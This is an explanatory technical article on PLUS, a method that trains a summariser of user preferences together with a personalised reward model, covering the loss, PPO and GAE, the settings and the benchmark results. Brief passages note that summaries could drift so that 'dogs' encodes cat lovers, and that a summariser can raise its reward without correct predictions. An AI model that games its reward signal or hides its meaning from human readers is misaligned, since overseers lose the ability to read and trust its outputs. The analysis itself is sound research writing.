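# Training a summariser and a reward model together: how the loop works, how it fails and how it is kept stable

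## What does it mean to train a summariser and a reward model together?

Training a summariser and a reward model together means fitting two language models to the same record of human preferences. The summariser reads a user's past conversations and writes a short description of what that user likes. The reward model reads the description and scores two candidate responses, predicting that the user will prefer the one with the higher score. The main example is PLUS (Preference Learning Using Summarization), from *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan et al., 2026).

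PLUS is a variation on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that helped turn raw language models into assistants. Lambert (2025) describes the three steps of RLHF in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. PLUS changes the second step by giving the reward model a text about the person whose judgement it must predict.

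### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry formula

Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking which response a person chose. These labels are noisy even when everyone follows the same instructions. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), trained labellers comparing summaries of Reddit posts agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A reward model therefore predicts the probability that a person would choose one response over the other.

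The usual formula for that probability is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. The reward model gives each response a single number r, and the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score has no meaning by itself.

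To build a reward model, developers typically take a language model and add a small output layer that turns its internal state at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word) into one number. They then train it to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss for each pair:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is small when the reward model is confident and correct. It is 0.05 if the model scores the chosen response 3 points above the rejected one, and 3.05 if it scores the rejected response 3 points above the chosen one. A model that cannot tell the two apart gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, so its loss is log 2, or about 0.693.

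### Why one reward model fails when users disagree

The formula has no variable for the individual user, so using it means assuming that all users share one scale of better and worse and that their disagreements are noise.

Suppose that half of all users want to hear about cats and half about dogs, and that the reward model sees only the two responses. Let d be the lead that it gives to the cat response. The average loss is then

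½ · [−log sigmoid(d)] + ½ · [−log sigmoid(−d)]

which is smallest at d = 0, where it equals 0.693. Any lean makes matters worse: at d = 2 the dog lovers cost so much that the average rises to 1.13. More data or a larger model would not help, because the input does not contain the thing that decides the answer. With an uneven split the failure takes another form. If 80% of users prefer cats, the best single model predicts cats for everyone, scores 80%, and is wrong about every dog lover.

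Nam and colleagues tested the case of evenly split preferences on Pets, a small dataset with 1,970 training pairs and 194 test pairs. A single Bradley-Terry reward model was 44.15% accurate (95% interval ±7 points, over three training runs), which is indistinguishable from chance. A variant that also learned how widely preferences vary did no better, at 46.20%, because nothing in its input identified the user. When the input also stated whether the user preferred cats or dogs, the same kind of reward model got every test pair right.

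A single correct word can lower the loss. If the input contains "cats" and the reward model has learned to score the cat response 5 points above the other one in that case, the loss falls from 0.693 to under 0.01.

### The summary as conditioning text

In practice, the reward model doesn't receive that word. Datasets often omit user identifiers for privacy, and an identifier wouldn't help with a new user anyway. The system instead has context, which consists of earlier conversations and perhaps a record of which responses the user chose. The summariser turns that context, c, into a short text, z. The reward model takes z as conditioning text in its input, so a score becomes r(A | z), the score of A given the summary.

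z can also take forms other than text. An earlier method compresses each user into a vector of 512 numbers, and a simpler one pastes the raw history into the reward model's input. Both reached 100% accuracy on Pets. But when Nam and colleagues took reward models that had seen only cats and dogs and tested them on users who cared about rabbits or birds, accuracy fell to 44.83% with the vector and 72.50% with the raw history. It was 93.67% with PLUS summaries and 85.83% with summaries from a summariser that had no special training. These figures come from 200 test pairs and three runs, with intervals of up to ten points either way, so the gap between the two kinds of summary is uncertain, but both clearly beat the vector. A user can also read a summary, and could correct it.

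With z in place, one loss covers both models:

L = −E[log sigmoid(r(A | z) − r(B | z))], with z sampled from the summariser given c

Here A is the response that the user chose, and E stands for the average over the users and pairs in the data and over the summaries that the summariser might write. The reward model's weights enter through r, and the summariser's weights enter through z. A summary is good to the extent that the reward model predicts the user's choice better with it than without it. No human grades the summaries, whereas in the work of Stiennon and colleagues the summary was the product and people judged its quality. If the reward model makes the best possible use of the summary, the fall in loss equals the information that the summary carries about the user's choice. In the example of cats against dogs, that is exactly one bit, or 0.693 in the units of the loss. A summary that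 described the user's taste for concise answers but didn't mention pets would not lower the loss.

### Why the summariser needs reinforcement learning

Ordinary gradient descent can train the reward model on this loss because, once a summary is written, the loss is a smooth function of the model's weights. The gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights. The adjustment is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gave to the user's actual choice, so it is largest where the prediction is worst.

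The summariser can't be trained by passing derivatives of the loss back through its text, because it draws one token after another from a probability distribution. A slight change in its weights makes some tokens slightly more likely, but the tokens already drawn are discrete and stay the same. It can't be trained by imitation either, since no one has written an ideal summary of each user. Instead, reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error. The summariser writes a whole summary, the reward model makes a prediction with it, and the summariser's weights are adjusted according to how good the prediction was. In reinforcement learning terms, the summariser is a policy. Its reward is the negative of the loss, log sigmoid(r(A | z) − r(B | z)), and it receives this reward only when the summary is complete.

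**Policy gradient.** The average reward is a sum over all possible summaries, each weighted by its probability. Differentiating that sum, and using the fact that the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, gives

gradient of average reward = E[reward(z) × gradient of log probability(z)]

The right-hand side can be estimated from sampled summaries, their rewards and the summariser's own probabilities, without the derivative of the reward. The estimate is noisy because it uses only a few samples.

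A summary's **advantage** is its reward minus a baseline. Subtracting the baseline reduces noise without biasing the result. For example, two sampled summaries of a cat lover might be "prefers cats", with a reward of −0.05, and "enjoys animals", with −0.69. Both rewards are negative, but with their average of −0.37 as the baseline, the first has an advantage of +0.32 and the second has −0.32. The update therefore makes the first more likely and the second less likely.

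**PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so developers often take several training steps on each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) warned in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that doing this without a limit often leads to destructively large updates. PPO compares the probability of each sampled token under the new and old policies, and removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If a useful token had a probability of 10% when the summariser sampled it, there is no further incentive to raise that probability once it passes 12%. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the average score was 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 with none. Those tasks used tiny networks, so the scores are weak evidence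 about language models, though the method carried over to them. PPO also trains another model, the critic, which estimates future reward to provide the baseline.

**GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation) does without the critic, which saves the memory of another large model. It samples several outputs for the same input and uses their average reward as the baseline. Each output's advantage is its reward minus that baseline, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example above, the two summaries would get advantages of +1 and −1. If every summary in a group earns the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

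**The KL penalty** subtracts from the reward an amount that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, estimated by averaging, over sampled texts, the log of the probability under the current policy minus the log of the probability under the reference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likens the penalty in spirit to PPO's clipping, but clipping limits each batch of updates, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the starting point. Stiennon and colleagues used it to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. According to Lambert, many developers now switch it off when they train models to reason. In that setting, the reward often comes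 from checking an answer, which is harder to exploit than a learned score.

### Four ways to arrange the training

The shared loss does not determine which model learns or when. The same choice arises whenever one model, the writer, produces a text that another model, the reader, uses. Here the summariser is the writer and the reward model is the reader.

The simplest way to train a summariser is to freeze the model that reads its summaries. In *RLPF*, Wu, Ning and colleagues (2025) trained a summariser on users' histories of films, books or places. A frozen general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, read each summary and tried to pick the user's next item from four choices. The summariser received a reward of 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one, with an adjustment for length and a KL penalty. This is the easiest case for reinforcement learning because the reward rule never changes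 during training, but the frozen model cannot learn to use the summaries any better.

Freezing the summariser removes reinforcement learning from the process. Developers prompt an existing model for summaries and train only the reward model on them. However, these summaries can leave out the information the reward model needs. In the Pets experiments, one summary from an untrained summariser described the user as someone who prefers short, factual information and rejects detailed anecdotes. That may well have been true of the conversations, but it didn't help the reward model choose between a cat and a dog.

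In sequential training, both models learn, one after the other. In standard RLHF, the reward model is trained first and stays fixed while the policy learns from it. A closer parallel is a system in which the writer is a rubric generator, which lists criteria for a good response to a task, and the reader is a judge, which applies them. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a generator that first learns to imitate a teacher's rubrics and then trains with GRPO against a fixed judge. A rubric earns a reward only if it is well formed and leads the judge to score the preferred response strictly higher.

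Finally, both models can train in a loop. PLUS alternates their updates, so one model learns while the other stays fixed, and then they swap. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) and *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) describe rubric systems that do much the same. Each system begins with a warm start, a round of supervised training that makes the generator and judge competent before they depend on each other. These systems differ from PLUS in two ways. Their rubrics describe what a task requires, while the summaries in PLUS describe what a person likes. Their judge also learns by reinforcement learning, as their generator does, whereas the reward model in PLUS learns by ordinary gradient descent.

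Training the two models together lets the reward model learn to use details that the summariser has only just begun to include. It also brings three risks. First, each model faces a moving target, because the summariser's reward and the summaries that the reward model reads both change during training. Second, the pair can settle on poor summaries, either because each model has adapted to the other's bad choice (interlocking) or because the summaries have come to contain little that the reward model uses (collapse). Third, the meaning of words can drift away from ordinary language. For example, the shared loss would be just as low if the summariser wrote "dogs" for every cat lover and the reward model learned to read it as "cats", but a person reading the summary would think that the cat lovers preferred dogs.

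## How does the training loop work, step by step?

In each round of PLUS training, the summariser writes about a batch of users, the reward model uses the summaries to predict choices those users made, and both models learn from the result. Nam and colleagues present the procedure as a short algorithm.

### One round of training

Each item in a batch has two parts. The first is the user's context, which consists of two to four past exchanges, each with the response the user chose and the one they rejected. The second is another preference pair from the same user, which is left out of the summariser's input. If it were included, the summariser could get a high reward by copying the answer into the summary. Because the pair is hidden, a summary helps only if it describes something about the user that carries over from the old exchanges to the new one.

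A round then goes as follows:

1. The summariser reads the context and samples one summary, z.
2. The reward model reads z together with each response in the further pair and gives each response a score. The summariser's reward is log sigmoid(r(A | z) − r(B | z)), where A is the response that the user chose.
3. PPO updates the summariser with these rewards, while the reward model's weights stay fixed.
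4. Gradient descent updates the reward model so that it gives the users' actual choices a higher probability, while the summariser's weights stay fixed.
5. The next batch begins, with both models slightly changed.

The first preprint has a minus sign before the logarithm in step 2. This is presumably a misprint, because implementing it literally would reward the summariser for misleading the reward model.

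The summariser's instructions vary with the dataset. Besides Pets, Nam and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and rated responses, from which they built artificial users who care about different qualities, such as helpfulness or honesty. They also used PRISM, a record of conversations between chatbots and about 1,500 real people in 75 countries. For these two datasets, they instructed the summariser not to dwell on the topics of past conversations, since someone who asked about tax last week may ask about cooking today. They left this instruction out of the Pets prompt because the preferences in that dataset are about topics. The finished summary goes into the reward model's input in the first person, as if the user were presenting a summary of their own preferences.

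Each summary's reward comes from only one preference pair per round, so it is a noisy measure of the summary's quality. A summary might correctly describe a user as a cat lover and still earn a low reward because the cat response in that pair was badly written and the user picked the other one. This noise should average out over many users.

After training, the summariser can describe a new user from a few past exchanges without changing its weights. The reward model can then use this summary to predict which of two responses the user would prefer. A developer can also paste the summary into the prompt of a different model, such as GPT-4o, and ask it to write a personalised response. The two uses can be combined by having one model write several responses and using the reward model to pick the one with the highest score for that user.

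### Simultaneous or alternating updates

The PLUS algorithm updates the summariser first and the reward model second. Nam and colleagues write, both in the paper and on their project page, *Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS)*, that the two models are updated "simultaneously", which makes sense as a contrast with sequential training.

The paper doesn't specify whether the reward model in step 4 trains on the summaries from step 1 or on new ones from the updated summariser, and this determines whether the order of the updates matters. If it reuses the step 1 summaries, steps 3 and 4 could be swapped without changing the result, because the rewards came from the old reward model and the summaries from the old summariser. The two updates would then be effectively simultaneous. If it uses new summaries, the reward model would learn from the updated summariser's output, so the updates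 would alternate. This would require a second round of text generation, which is often the slowest part of this kind of training.

It is also unclear how much each model changes before the other is updated. M is the number of gradient steps a model takes on a batch in the algorithm, but the table of settings uses M for the micro-batch size, the number of examples a processor handles at once. The table sets this size to 2, which doesn't affect how much the model changes.

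In the first preprint, the summariser wrote 256 summaries per round for most datasets and trained on them in batches of 128, while the reward model trained on all 256 together. If each model went through the summaries once, the summariser took two steps for each reward model step. On Pets, where the summariser wrote 128 summaries per round and trained in batches of 32, it would have taken four.

### How one reward reaches every token

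In a summary of 60 tokens, the first 59 receive only the KL penalty. PPO adjusts the probability of all 60, so it needs a way to estimate how much each token contributed to the final reward. PLUS uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which relies on the critic's predictions of that reward.

Let V(t) be the critic's forecast just before the summariser writes token t, given the context and the tokens so far. Leaving the KL penalty aside, each token changes the forecast by

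δ(t) = V(t+1) − V(t)

For the last token, the actual reward takes the place of V(t+1). A token's advantage is its own change plus a shrinking share of the later ones:

advantage(t) = δ(t) + λ·δ(t+1) + λ²·δ(t+2) + …

PLUS sets λ to 0.95. The formula also has a discount, γ, that shrinks later rewards. PLUS sets it to 1, so a long summary doesn't lose reward just because it took longer to write.

Suppose that a summary consists of "prefers", "cats" and an end marker, and that it earns a reward of −0.20. The critic forecasts −0.60 both at the start and after "prefers", and its forecast rises to −0.25 after "cats". The three changes are 0, +0.35 and, from the last forecast to the actual reward, +0.05. The three advantages are about 0.38, 0.40 and 0.05. "Prefers" gets almost as much credit as "cats" because it came immediately before it, even though "prefers" did not change the forecast.

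With λ at 0, "prefers" would correctly get no credit, but every token's credit would depend on the critic's forecasts being accurate from one word to the next. With λ at 1, each token would get the final reward minus the forecast just before it. This depends less on the critic, but each token's credit would also include all the chance variation in the rest of the summary. The value of 0.95 is a compromise. The weight of a later change in the forecast halves about every 14 tokens, so a word 50 tokens before "cats" would get an advantage of only 0.03 from the change at "cats".

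The opening words of a summary therefore depend heavily on the critic. In PLUS, the critic's predictions are always somewhat out of date, because it learns from past rewards while the reward model keeps changing. The first preprint gives the critic the same learning rate as the reward model, 9 × 10⁻⁶, but a later version lists 9 × 10⁻⁷. If the later figure is right, the critic's learning rate is a tenth of the reward model's.

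### A worked update

In this example, a user loves cats, and there are two responses, one about cats and one about dogs. The summariser writes "enjoys animals" 60% of the time and "prefers cats" 40% of the time. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat each summary as a single choice instead of a string of tokens.

Given "enjoys animals", the reward model scores the cat response at 0.6 and the dog response at 0.4. The margin is 0.2, so the reward is log sigmoid(0.2) = −0.598. Given "prefers cats", the scores are 1.3 and −0.2. The margin is 1.5 and the reward is −0.201.

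The average reward, weighted by how often each summary appears, is −0.439. If the critic predicts exactly this value, the advantage is −0.16 for "enjoys animals" and +0.24 for "prefers cats". PPO makes the first less likely and the second more likely. If the probability of "prefers cats" rises from 40% to 45%, the average reward improves to −0.419, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

Gradient descent then updates the reward model. For each example, it raises the score of the chosen response and lowers the score of the rejected one. Both scores change by the step size times one minus the probability that the model assigned to the actual choice. In this example, the step size is 0.5, and the batch also contains a dog lover for whom the summariser wrote "enjoys animals".

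With "prefers cats", the reward model gave the actual choice a probability of 82%, so the cat response's score rises by 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 and the dog response's score falls by the same amount. With "enjoys animals", the two users' choices have opposite effects. The cat lover's choice had a probability of 55%, which raises the cat response's score by 0.225. The dog lover's choice had a probability of 45%, which lowers it by 0.275. The decrease is larger, so the cat response's small lead under this vague summary shrinks.

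| Summary of the cat lover | Scores before (cat, dog) | Reward before | Scores after (cat, dog) | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "enjoys animals" | 0.60, 0.40 | −0.598 | 0.55, 0.45 | −0.644 |
| "prefers cats" | 1.30, −0.20 | −0.201 | 1.39, −0.29 | −0.171 |

The gap between the two rewards has grown from 0.40 to 0.47, so the next round pushes the summariser more strongly towards naming the animal. If it names the animal more often, the reward model gets more examples in which the name determines the correct judgement. In this example, each model's improvement makes the other's next training step more useful, which is the argument for training them together.

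The outcome depends on having the dog lover in the batch. Without that user, the reward model would have learned from both summaries that the cat response wins. The margin under "enjoys animals" would have grown from 0.2 to 0.65, and the gap between the two rewards would have shrunk to 0.25. The reward model would have become more accurate on that batch while weakening the training signal for specific summaries. A batch therefore needs users who disagree, and the same vague summary must appear for users on both sides.

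The example also treats each score as if it could change independently. In a real reward model, all scores come from the same weights, so an update made with one summary also changes the scores the model gives with the other.

### The settings

Nam and colleagues built PLUS on OpenRLHF, an open-source framework for reinforcement learning with language models, and kept its defaults for settings that they don't list. The main ones are these:

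| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser's learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Limits how far each step moves the summariser |
| Reward model's learning rate | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | Does the same for the reward model, at 18 times the size |
| PPO clipping | 0.2 | Removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than 20% on one batch |
| KL coefficient | 0.01, or 0.001 for Pets and PRISM | Sets the cost of moving away from the original summariser |
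| Batch size | 256, or 128 for Pets | Sets how many users each round covers |
| Warm-up | First 3% of steps | Raises the learning rate gradually at the start |
| Maximum gradient norm | 1 | Shrinks unusually large updates |
| Summary length | Under 50 or 100 words | Keeps the text short, but only as a request in the prompt |

The summariser has 3 billion parameters, and the reward model has either 0.5 billion or 3 billion. All the models come from the Qwen and Llama families. Each round also uses the critic and a frozen copy of the original summariser, which is needed for the KL penalty, so there are four models in total. For most datasets the system ran on four L40 graphics processors, which is modest for the field.

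PLUS uses the Adam optimiser, which scales each step so that a weight typically moves by no more than about the learning rate. The reward model's learning rate is about 18 times the summariser's, so each step can move its weights about 18 times as far. If the summariser takes two steps per round and the reward model takes one, the ratio per round is about nine. The two models have different weights, so the first ratio doesn't mean that the reward model's behaviour changes 18 times as fast.

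The loop also runs for only a few rounds, so the two models have few chances to learn from each other. The main UltraFeedback training set has about 10,000 pairs, and one pass through it takes about 39 rounds. One pass through the 1,970 pairs in Pets takes about 15.

Nam and colleagues leave the KL penalty out of the equation for the summariser's objective but list a coefficient for it among the settings. They report that lowering the coefficient to 0.001 worked well on Pets and PRISM. Even at the higher value, 0.01, the penalty is small compared with the rewards. In the worked example, the better summary's reward is 0.397 higher than the vague one's. At 0.01, the penalty for a 60-token summary would cancel that gain only if each token had become, on average, about twice as likely as under the original summariser. At 0.001, each token would have to be about 750 times as likely, which is impossible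 for any token that the original model gave a reasonable chance. The penalty can discourage changes that gain nothing, but it does little to prevent a summary that clearly helps the reward model, even if the wording is no longer ordinary English. The low learning rate and the small number of rounds probably do more to keep the summariser near its starting point.

For Pets and UltraFeedback, the prompt asks for a summary of fewer than 50 words. For PRISM, the limit is 50 words in one version of the paper and 100 in a later one. The later version's prompt also suggests that people tend to differ in how much they care about length, diversity and fluency. The reward has no explicit length penalty, unlike the reward Wu and colleagues used to train their summariser. If longer summaries helped the reward model, only the KL penalty would discourage summaries over the limit.

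### Why PPO?

PPO was designed for a single learner whose reward rule stays the same. Nam and colleagues chose it for PLUS because it had done well in cooperative multi-agent tasks, where several learners share a goal and each one's rewards change as the others learn. The two studies they cite are both about games.

In the first, *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained teams to win battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controlled one unit and learned with its own PPO objective, treating its teammates as part of the environment. The teams did as well as or better than teams trained with leading methods that estimate the whole team's future reward jointly. In theory, independent learning should work poorly because each agent's environment changes as its teammates learn. The researchers suggested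 that PPO may be robust to some forms of this instability.

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2022) tested PPO more widely in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, using four test beds that included StarCraft, a football simulator and the card game Hanabi. PPO often matched or beat the competing methods with little tuning. They suggested that clipping helps because it keeps any one agent's behaviour from changing abruptly while the others are learning. They advised a clipping limit below 0.2, whereas PLUS uses exactly 0.2.

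The two studies support the claim that PPO can cope when other learners are changing. Hanabi is the most similar of these games to PLUS, since one player's hint is useful only if another player interprets it correctly. But every agent in these games learned with PPO, so clipping restrained all of them, whereas in PLUS it restrains only the summariser. The reward model, which determines the summariser's rewards, learns by ordinary gradient descent, at a higher learning rate and without clipping. If Yu and colleagues are right about why clipping helps, PPO protects the reward model from sudden changes in the summaries but does much less to protect the summariser from sudden changes in its rewards.

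A game agent usually starts out acting at random, picks from a short list of moves and learns over millions of steps. The summariser starts out as a competent writer, picks from more than 100,000 tokens and may have only a few dozen rounds to learn. PPO's good results in games make it sensible to try for summarisation, but they don't show that it is the best choice.

Nam and colleagues don't compare PPO with another reinforcement learning algorithm, so their results don't show whether PPO is the best choice. GRPO is an obvious alternative. It would calculate its baseline from the current reward model's scores for several summaries of the same user, so the baseline would never be out of date, unlike the critic's predictions in PPO. But the summariser would have to write those extra summaries in every round. OpenRLHF now includes both algorithms, so the comparison should be fairly easy to run.

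## Does training both models beat training only one?

PLUS, which trains both models, predicts artificial users' choices better than the same kind of reward model trained on summaries from an untrained summariser. The lead is about ten percentage points with two kinds of user and about five with four. With real people, the lead is small for users in the training data and disappears for new ones. It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the loop itself, because Nam and colleagues did not try training each model once, in turn.

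### The test sets and the competing methods

The experiments use five test sets, which differ mainly in how much the test users resemble the training users.

| Test set | Users | Training pairs | Test pairs | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | Artificial, prefer cats or dogs | 1,970 | 194 | The preference pairs |
| Pets with new animals | Artificial, prefer rabbits or birds | None (reuses the Pets models) | 200 | The animals |
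| UltraFeedback-P2 | Artificial, two kinds | 10,000 | 2,000 | The users' histories, but not the kinds of user |
| UltraFeedback-P4 | Artificial, four kinds | 40,000 | 2,000 | As for P2 |
| PRISM | Real people | 20,000 | 1,000 | The conversations, and in a further test the people |

In P4, each kind of user cares about a different quality: helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or following instructions. P2 has two of these kinds.

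The simplest alternative to PLUS is a single reward model shared by all users, which has no information about the individual user. A variant also learns how widely preferences vary. Three other methods use the same user history as PLUS. Variational Preference Learning (VPL) compresses the history into a vector, the second method adds the unedited history to the reward model's input, and the third trains a reward model on summaries from an untrained summariser. The third is the most useful comparison here because it amounts to PLUS with only the reward model trained.

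Nam and colleagues also trained an "oracle", a reward model that reads a true one-sentence statement of what the user cares about. Its accuracy roughly indicates how much a perfect summary would help, but it isn't a strict upper limit, since a longer description might help the reward model more.

### Results with artificial users

The Pets test is too easy to separate the better methods. PLUS scored 99.8% and summaries from an untrained summariser scored 96.2%, a difference of about seven of the 194 test pairs. With new animals, PLUS had a larger lead of eight points, but that figure is more uncertain.

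The results on UltraFeedback are clearer. In the table below, results for the 0.5-billion-parameter reward model are averages over three training runs, with 95% intervals for P2, while those for the 3-billion-parameter models come from one run each. The last two rows show how much of the gap between the shared model and the oracle each method closes.

| | P2, Qwen 0.5B | P2, Qwen 3B | P2, Llama 3B | P4, Qwen 0.5B | P4, Qwen 3B | P4, Llama 3B |
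|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward model | 58.1 ± 0.7 | 58.8 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 56.3 | 56.4 |
| Untrained summariser | 59.9 ± 0.5 | 59.7 | 59.4 | 56.9 | 58.8 | 57.9 |
| PLUS | 69.4 ± 2.7 | 69.9 | 66.9 | 62.1 | 62.5 | 62.8 |
| Oracle | 69.1 ± 0.7 | 69.0 | 68.0 | 70.6 | 73.1 | 73.8 |
| Gap closed, untrained | 16% | 9% | 18% | 20% | 15% | 9% |
| Gap closed, PLUS | 103% | 109% | 90% | 50% | 37% | 37% |

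PLUS does about as well as the oracle on P2 and covers between a third and a half of the distance to it on P4. An earlier version of the paper reported individual runs for the small reward model on P4. Each is within a point of the average shown here, so the five-point lead over untrained summaries is unlikely to be due to one unusual run. The test set adds about two points of uncertainty to every figure, but this matters less for comparisons because all the methods are tested on the same pairs.

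The paper's headline figure is a gain of 11–77% over the shared reward model. The lower number matches the relative gain on P4 with the 3B Qwen model, where accuracy rose from 56.3% to 62.5%. No gain in the final table matches the upper number, and the largest, on Pets, is 56 points, or 126% in relative terms. The accuracies in the table are therefore a better guide than the headline range.

PLUS also varied more from run to run. Its standard deviation on P2 was 1.1 points, compared with 0.2 for the untrained summariser and 0.3 for the shared model. Three runs are too few to measure the spread well, but some extra variation is to be expected when two models learn from each other, because a small early difference in one can change what the other learns.

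The methods that use the history without a trained summariser gained very little. With the small reward model on P2, the vector gave 58.4% and the unedited history 59.6%, both at most two points above having no information about the user. A larger reward model, with 3 billion parameters, did no better, giving 59.3% with the unedited history. The history evidently contains useful information, since it is the only source of PLUS's ten extra points, but a reward model trained in the ordinary way doesn't learn to use it.

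Some of that information is available even without the labels that mark which past response the user rejected. When Nam and colleagues gave the summariser only the chosen responses, PLUS still scored 68.3% on P2 and 62.5% on P4. This makes the method more practical, because most chatbot users see one response at a time and never choose between two.

### Why P4 is harder

One possible reason for the larger gap on P4 is that the summariser lacks information about which qualities matter. Nam and colleagues tested something close to this by adding a sentence to the input that named the four qualities. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 62.7%, which is within the noise. Naming the qualities doesn't help much if the summariser can't identify which one applies to the user.

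The history may be too short to tell the kinds of user apart. A choice between two responses provides at most one bit of information, which can separate two kinds of user. Separating four takes at least two choices, and two are enough only if they happen to divide the four kinds evenly. Suppose the four quality ratings were unrelated and users always chose the response that was better on the quality they cared about. Each other kind of user would then have a 1/8 chance of making the same three past choices as a given user. The chance that none of the three other kinds matched on all three would be (7/8)³, or 67%. With two past choices, it would be 42%.

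The real figures are probably lower, because helpful responses also tend to be truthful. So on P4 the oracle has information that often isn't in the history, and no summariser could close the whole gap. The share of the gap that PLUS closes therefore understates how well PLUS uses the history.

### Results with real people

PRISM is a more realistic test, and PLUS does less well on it. Nam and colleagues trained on 1,000 PRISM participants. They assumed that a person's tastes are stable across topics, so a model that had learned from five of someone's conversations should be able to predict their choices in a sixth. They tested the models on 308 people who weren't in the training data.

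| Method | Known users, new conversations | New users |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward model | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| Shared model that also learns how preferences vary | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| VPL (vector) | 60.4 | 59.1 |
| Unedited history | 60.1 | 60.6 |
| Untrained summariser | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| PLUS | 62.9 | 59.7 |
| Oracle (the user's survey answers) | 62.6 | 62.3 |

PLUS scores highest for known users, but with 1,000 test pairs, each score is uncertain by about three points. Its 3.1-point lead over the shared model is therefore borderline, and its 1.6-point lead over untrained summaries could easily be chance.

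For new users, the order is nearly reversed. PLUS scored 59.7%, which is 3.2 points below the shared model and 5.6 below the variant that learns how preferences vary. Nam and colleagues think that the shared models did well by predicting what the majority would choose, and that PRISM is too small for the variety of tastes in it. This explanation is plausible and fits the poor results of the other personalised methods. The oracle also did slightly worse than the shared model, even though it had each person's ratings of how much they cared about eight attributes, such as factuality and creativity.

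But the majority explanation doesn't account for the difference between PLUS and the version with an untrained summariser, since both are personalised and had the same data. Training the summariser raised accuracy by 1.6 points for known users and lowered it by 2.6 for new ones. Overfitting would produce this pattern. PRISM has only about 20 training pairs per person, so the two models may have learned to associate particular phrases in the summaries with particular people's choices, which wouldn't help with new users. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. More training runs would help settle the question, as would comparing accuracy on the training pairs with accuracy on new pairs.

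The result matters because serving new users without retraining is one of the main attractions of a summariser. PLUS handles new histories on UltraFeedback, but those histories come from the same two or four kinds of artificial user it trained on. PLUS did better in a different test, where its summaries of these 308 people helped GPT-4 models write responses that suited those people.

### Freezing one model

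To test whether both models need to learn, Nam and colleagues repeated the UltraFeedback experiments with one model's weights fixed. They call the fixed model "static". Most of these results come from one run. That includes the 0.5B results on P4, so they differ slightly from the averages above.

| What learned | Reward model | P2 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser only | Static 0.5B | 53.5 | 49.5 |
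| Summariser only | Static 1.5B | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| Summariser only | Static 3B | 42.2 | 53.5 |
| Reward model only, untrained 3B summariser | 0.5B | 59.9 | 56.4 |
| Reward model only, untrained 3B summariser | 3B | 59.7 | 58.8 |
| Reward model only, GPT-4o summaries | 3B | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| Both | 0.5B | 69.4 | 61.8 |
| Both | 3B | 69.9 | 62.5 |

The comparison with GPT-4o tests whether using a better writer can replace training the summariser. GPT-4o is far more capable than the 3B summariser, but on P2 its summaries were no more useful than those of the small untrained model, and joint training beat GPT-4o's summaries by more than ten points. General writing ability is evidently not enough to identify which facts about a user the reward model will need.

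The evidence from P4 is weaker. There, GPT-4o's summaries were two points better than the untrained model's, and joint training's lead shrinks to 1.7 points. That is about 33 of the 2,000 test pairs, and each method was run only once, so the two methods could be equally good. Nam and colleagues report that co-adaptation beats a reward model trained on a proprietary model's summaries by 10%, but that figure applies only to P2.

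Training only the summariser seems to give much worse results. With 2,000 pairs, guessing would usually score between 47.8% and 52.2%. Three of the six results fall in that range, two are slightly above it, and one, at 42.2%, is far below it.

These numbers are too low to be a fair test of the idea. A reward model that had trained on P2 and ignored the summaries would score about 58%, because that is what the shared model scores. The static models score well below this, so they had almost certainly not trained on these preferences. The paper doesn't specify whether they had any preference training.

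The static 3B model's accuracy of 42.2% is easier to understand if the static reward models had not been trained to score responses. Before training, the weights in a reward model's output layer are usually random. The scores may still reflect real features of a response, such as its length or level of detail, but whether more detail raises or lowers the score is a matter of luck. Reversing every prediction of the static 3B model would give 57.8%, close to the shared model's accuracy, so the static model seems to have responded to some of the right features in the wrong direction.

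Training a summariser against such a model can seem to work, because the reward depends on the size of the error as well as on which response scores higher. Suppose the reward model scores the user's chosen response 2 points below the other one, giving a reward of log sigmoid(−2) = −2.13. If rewording the summary reduces the difference to 0.1, the reward rises to −0.74, but the reward model still predicts the wrong response.

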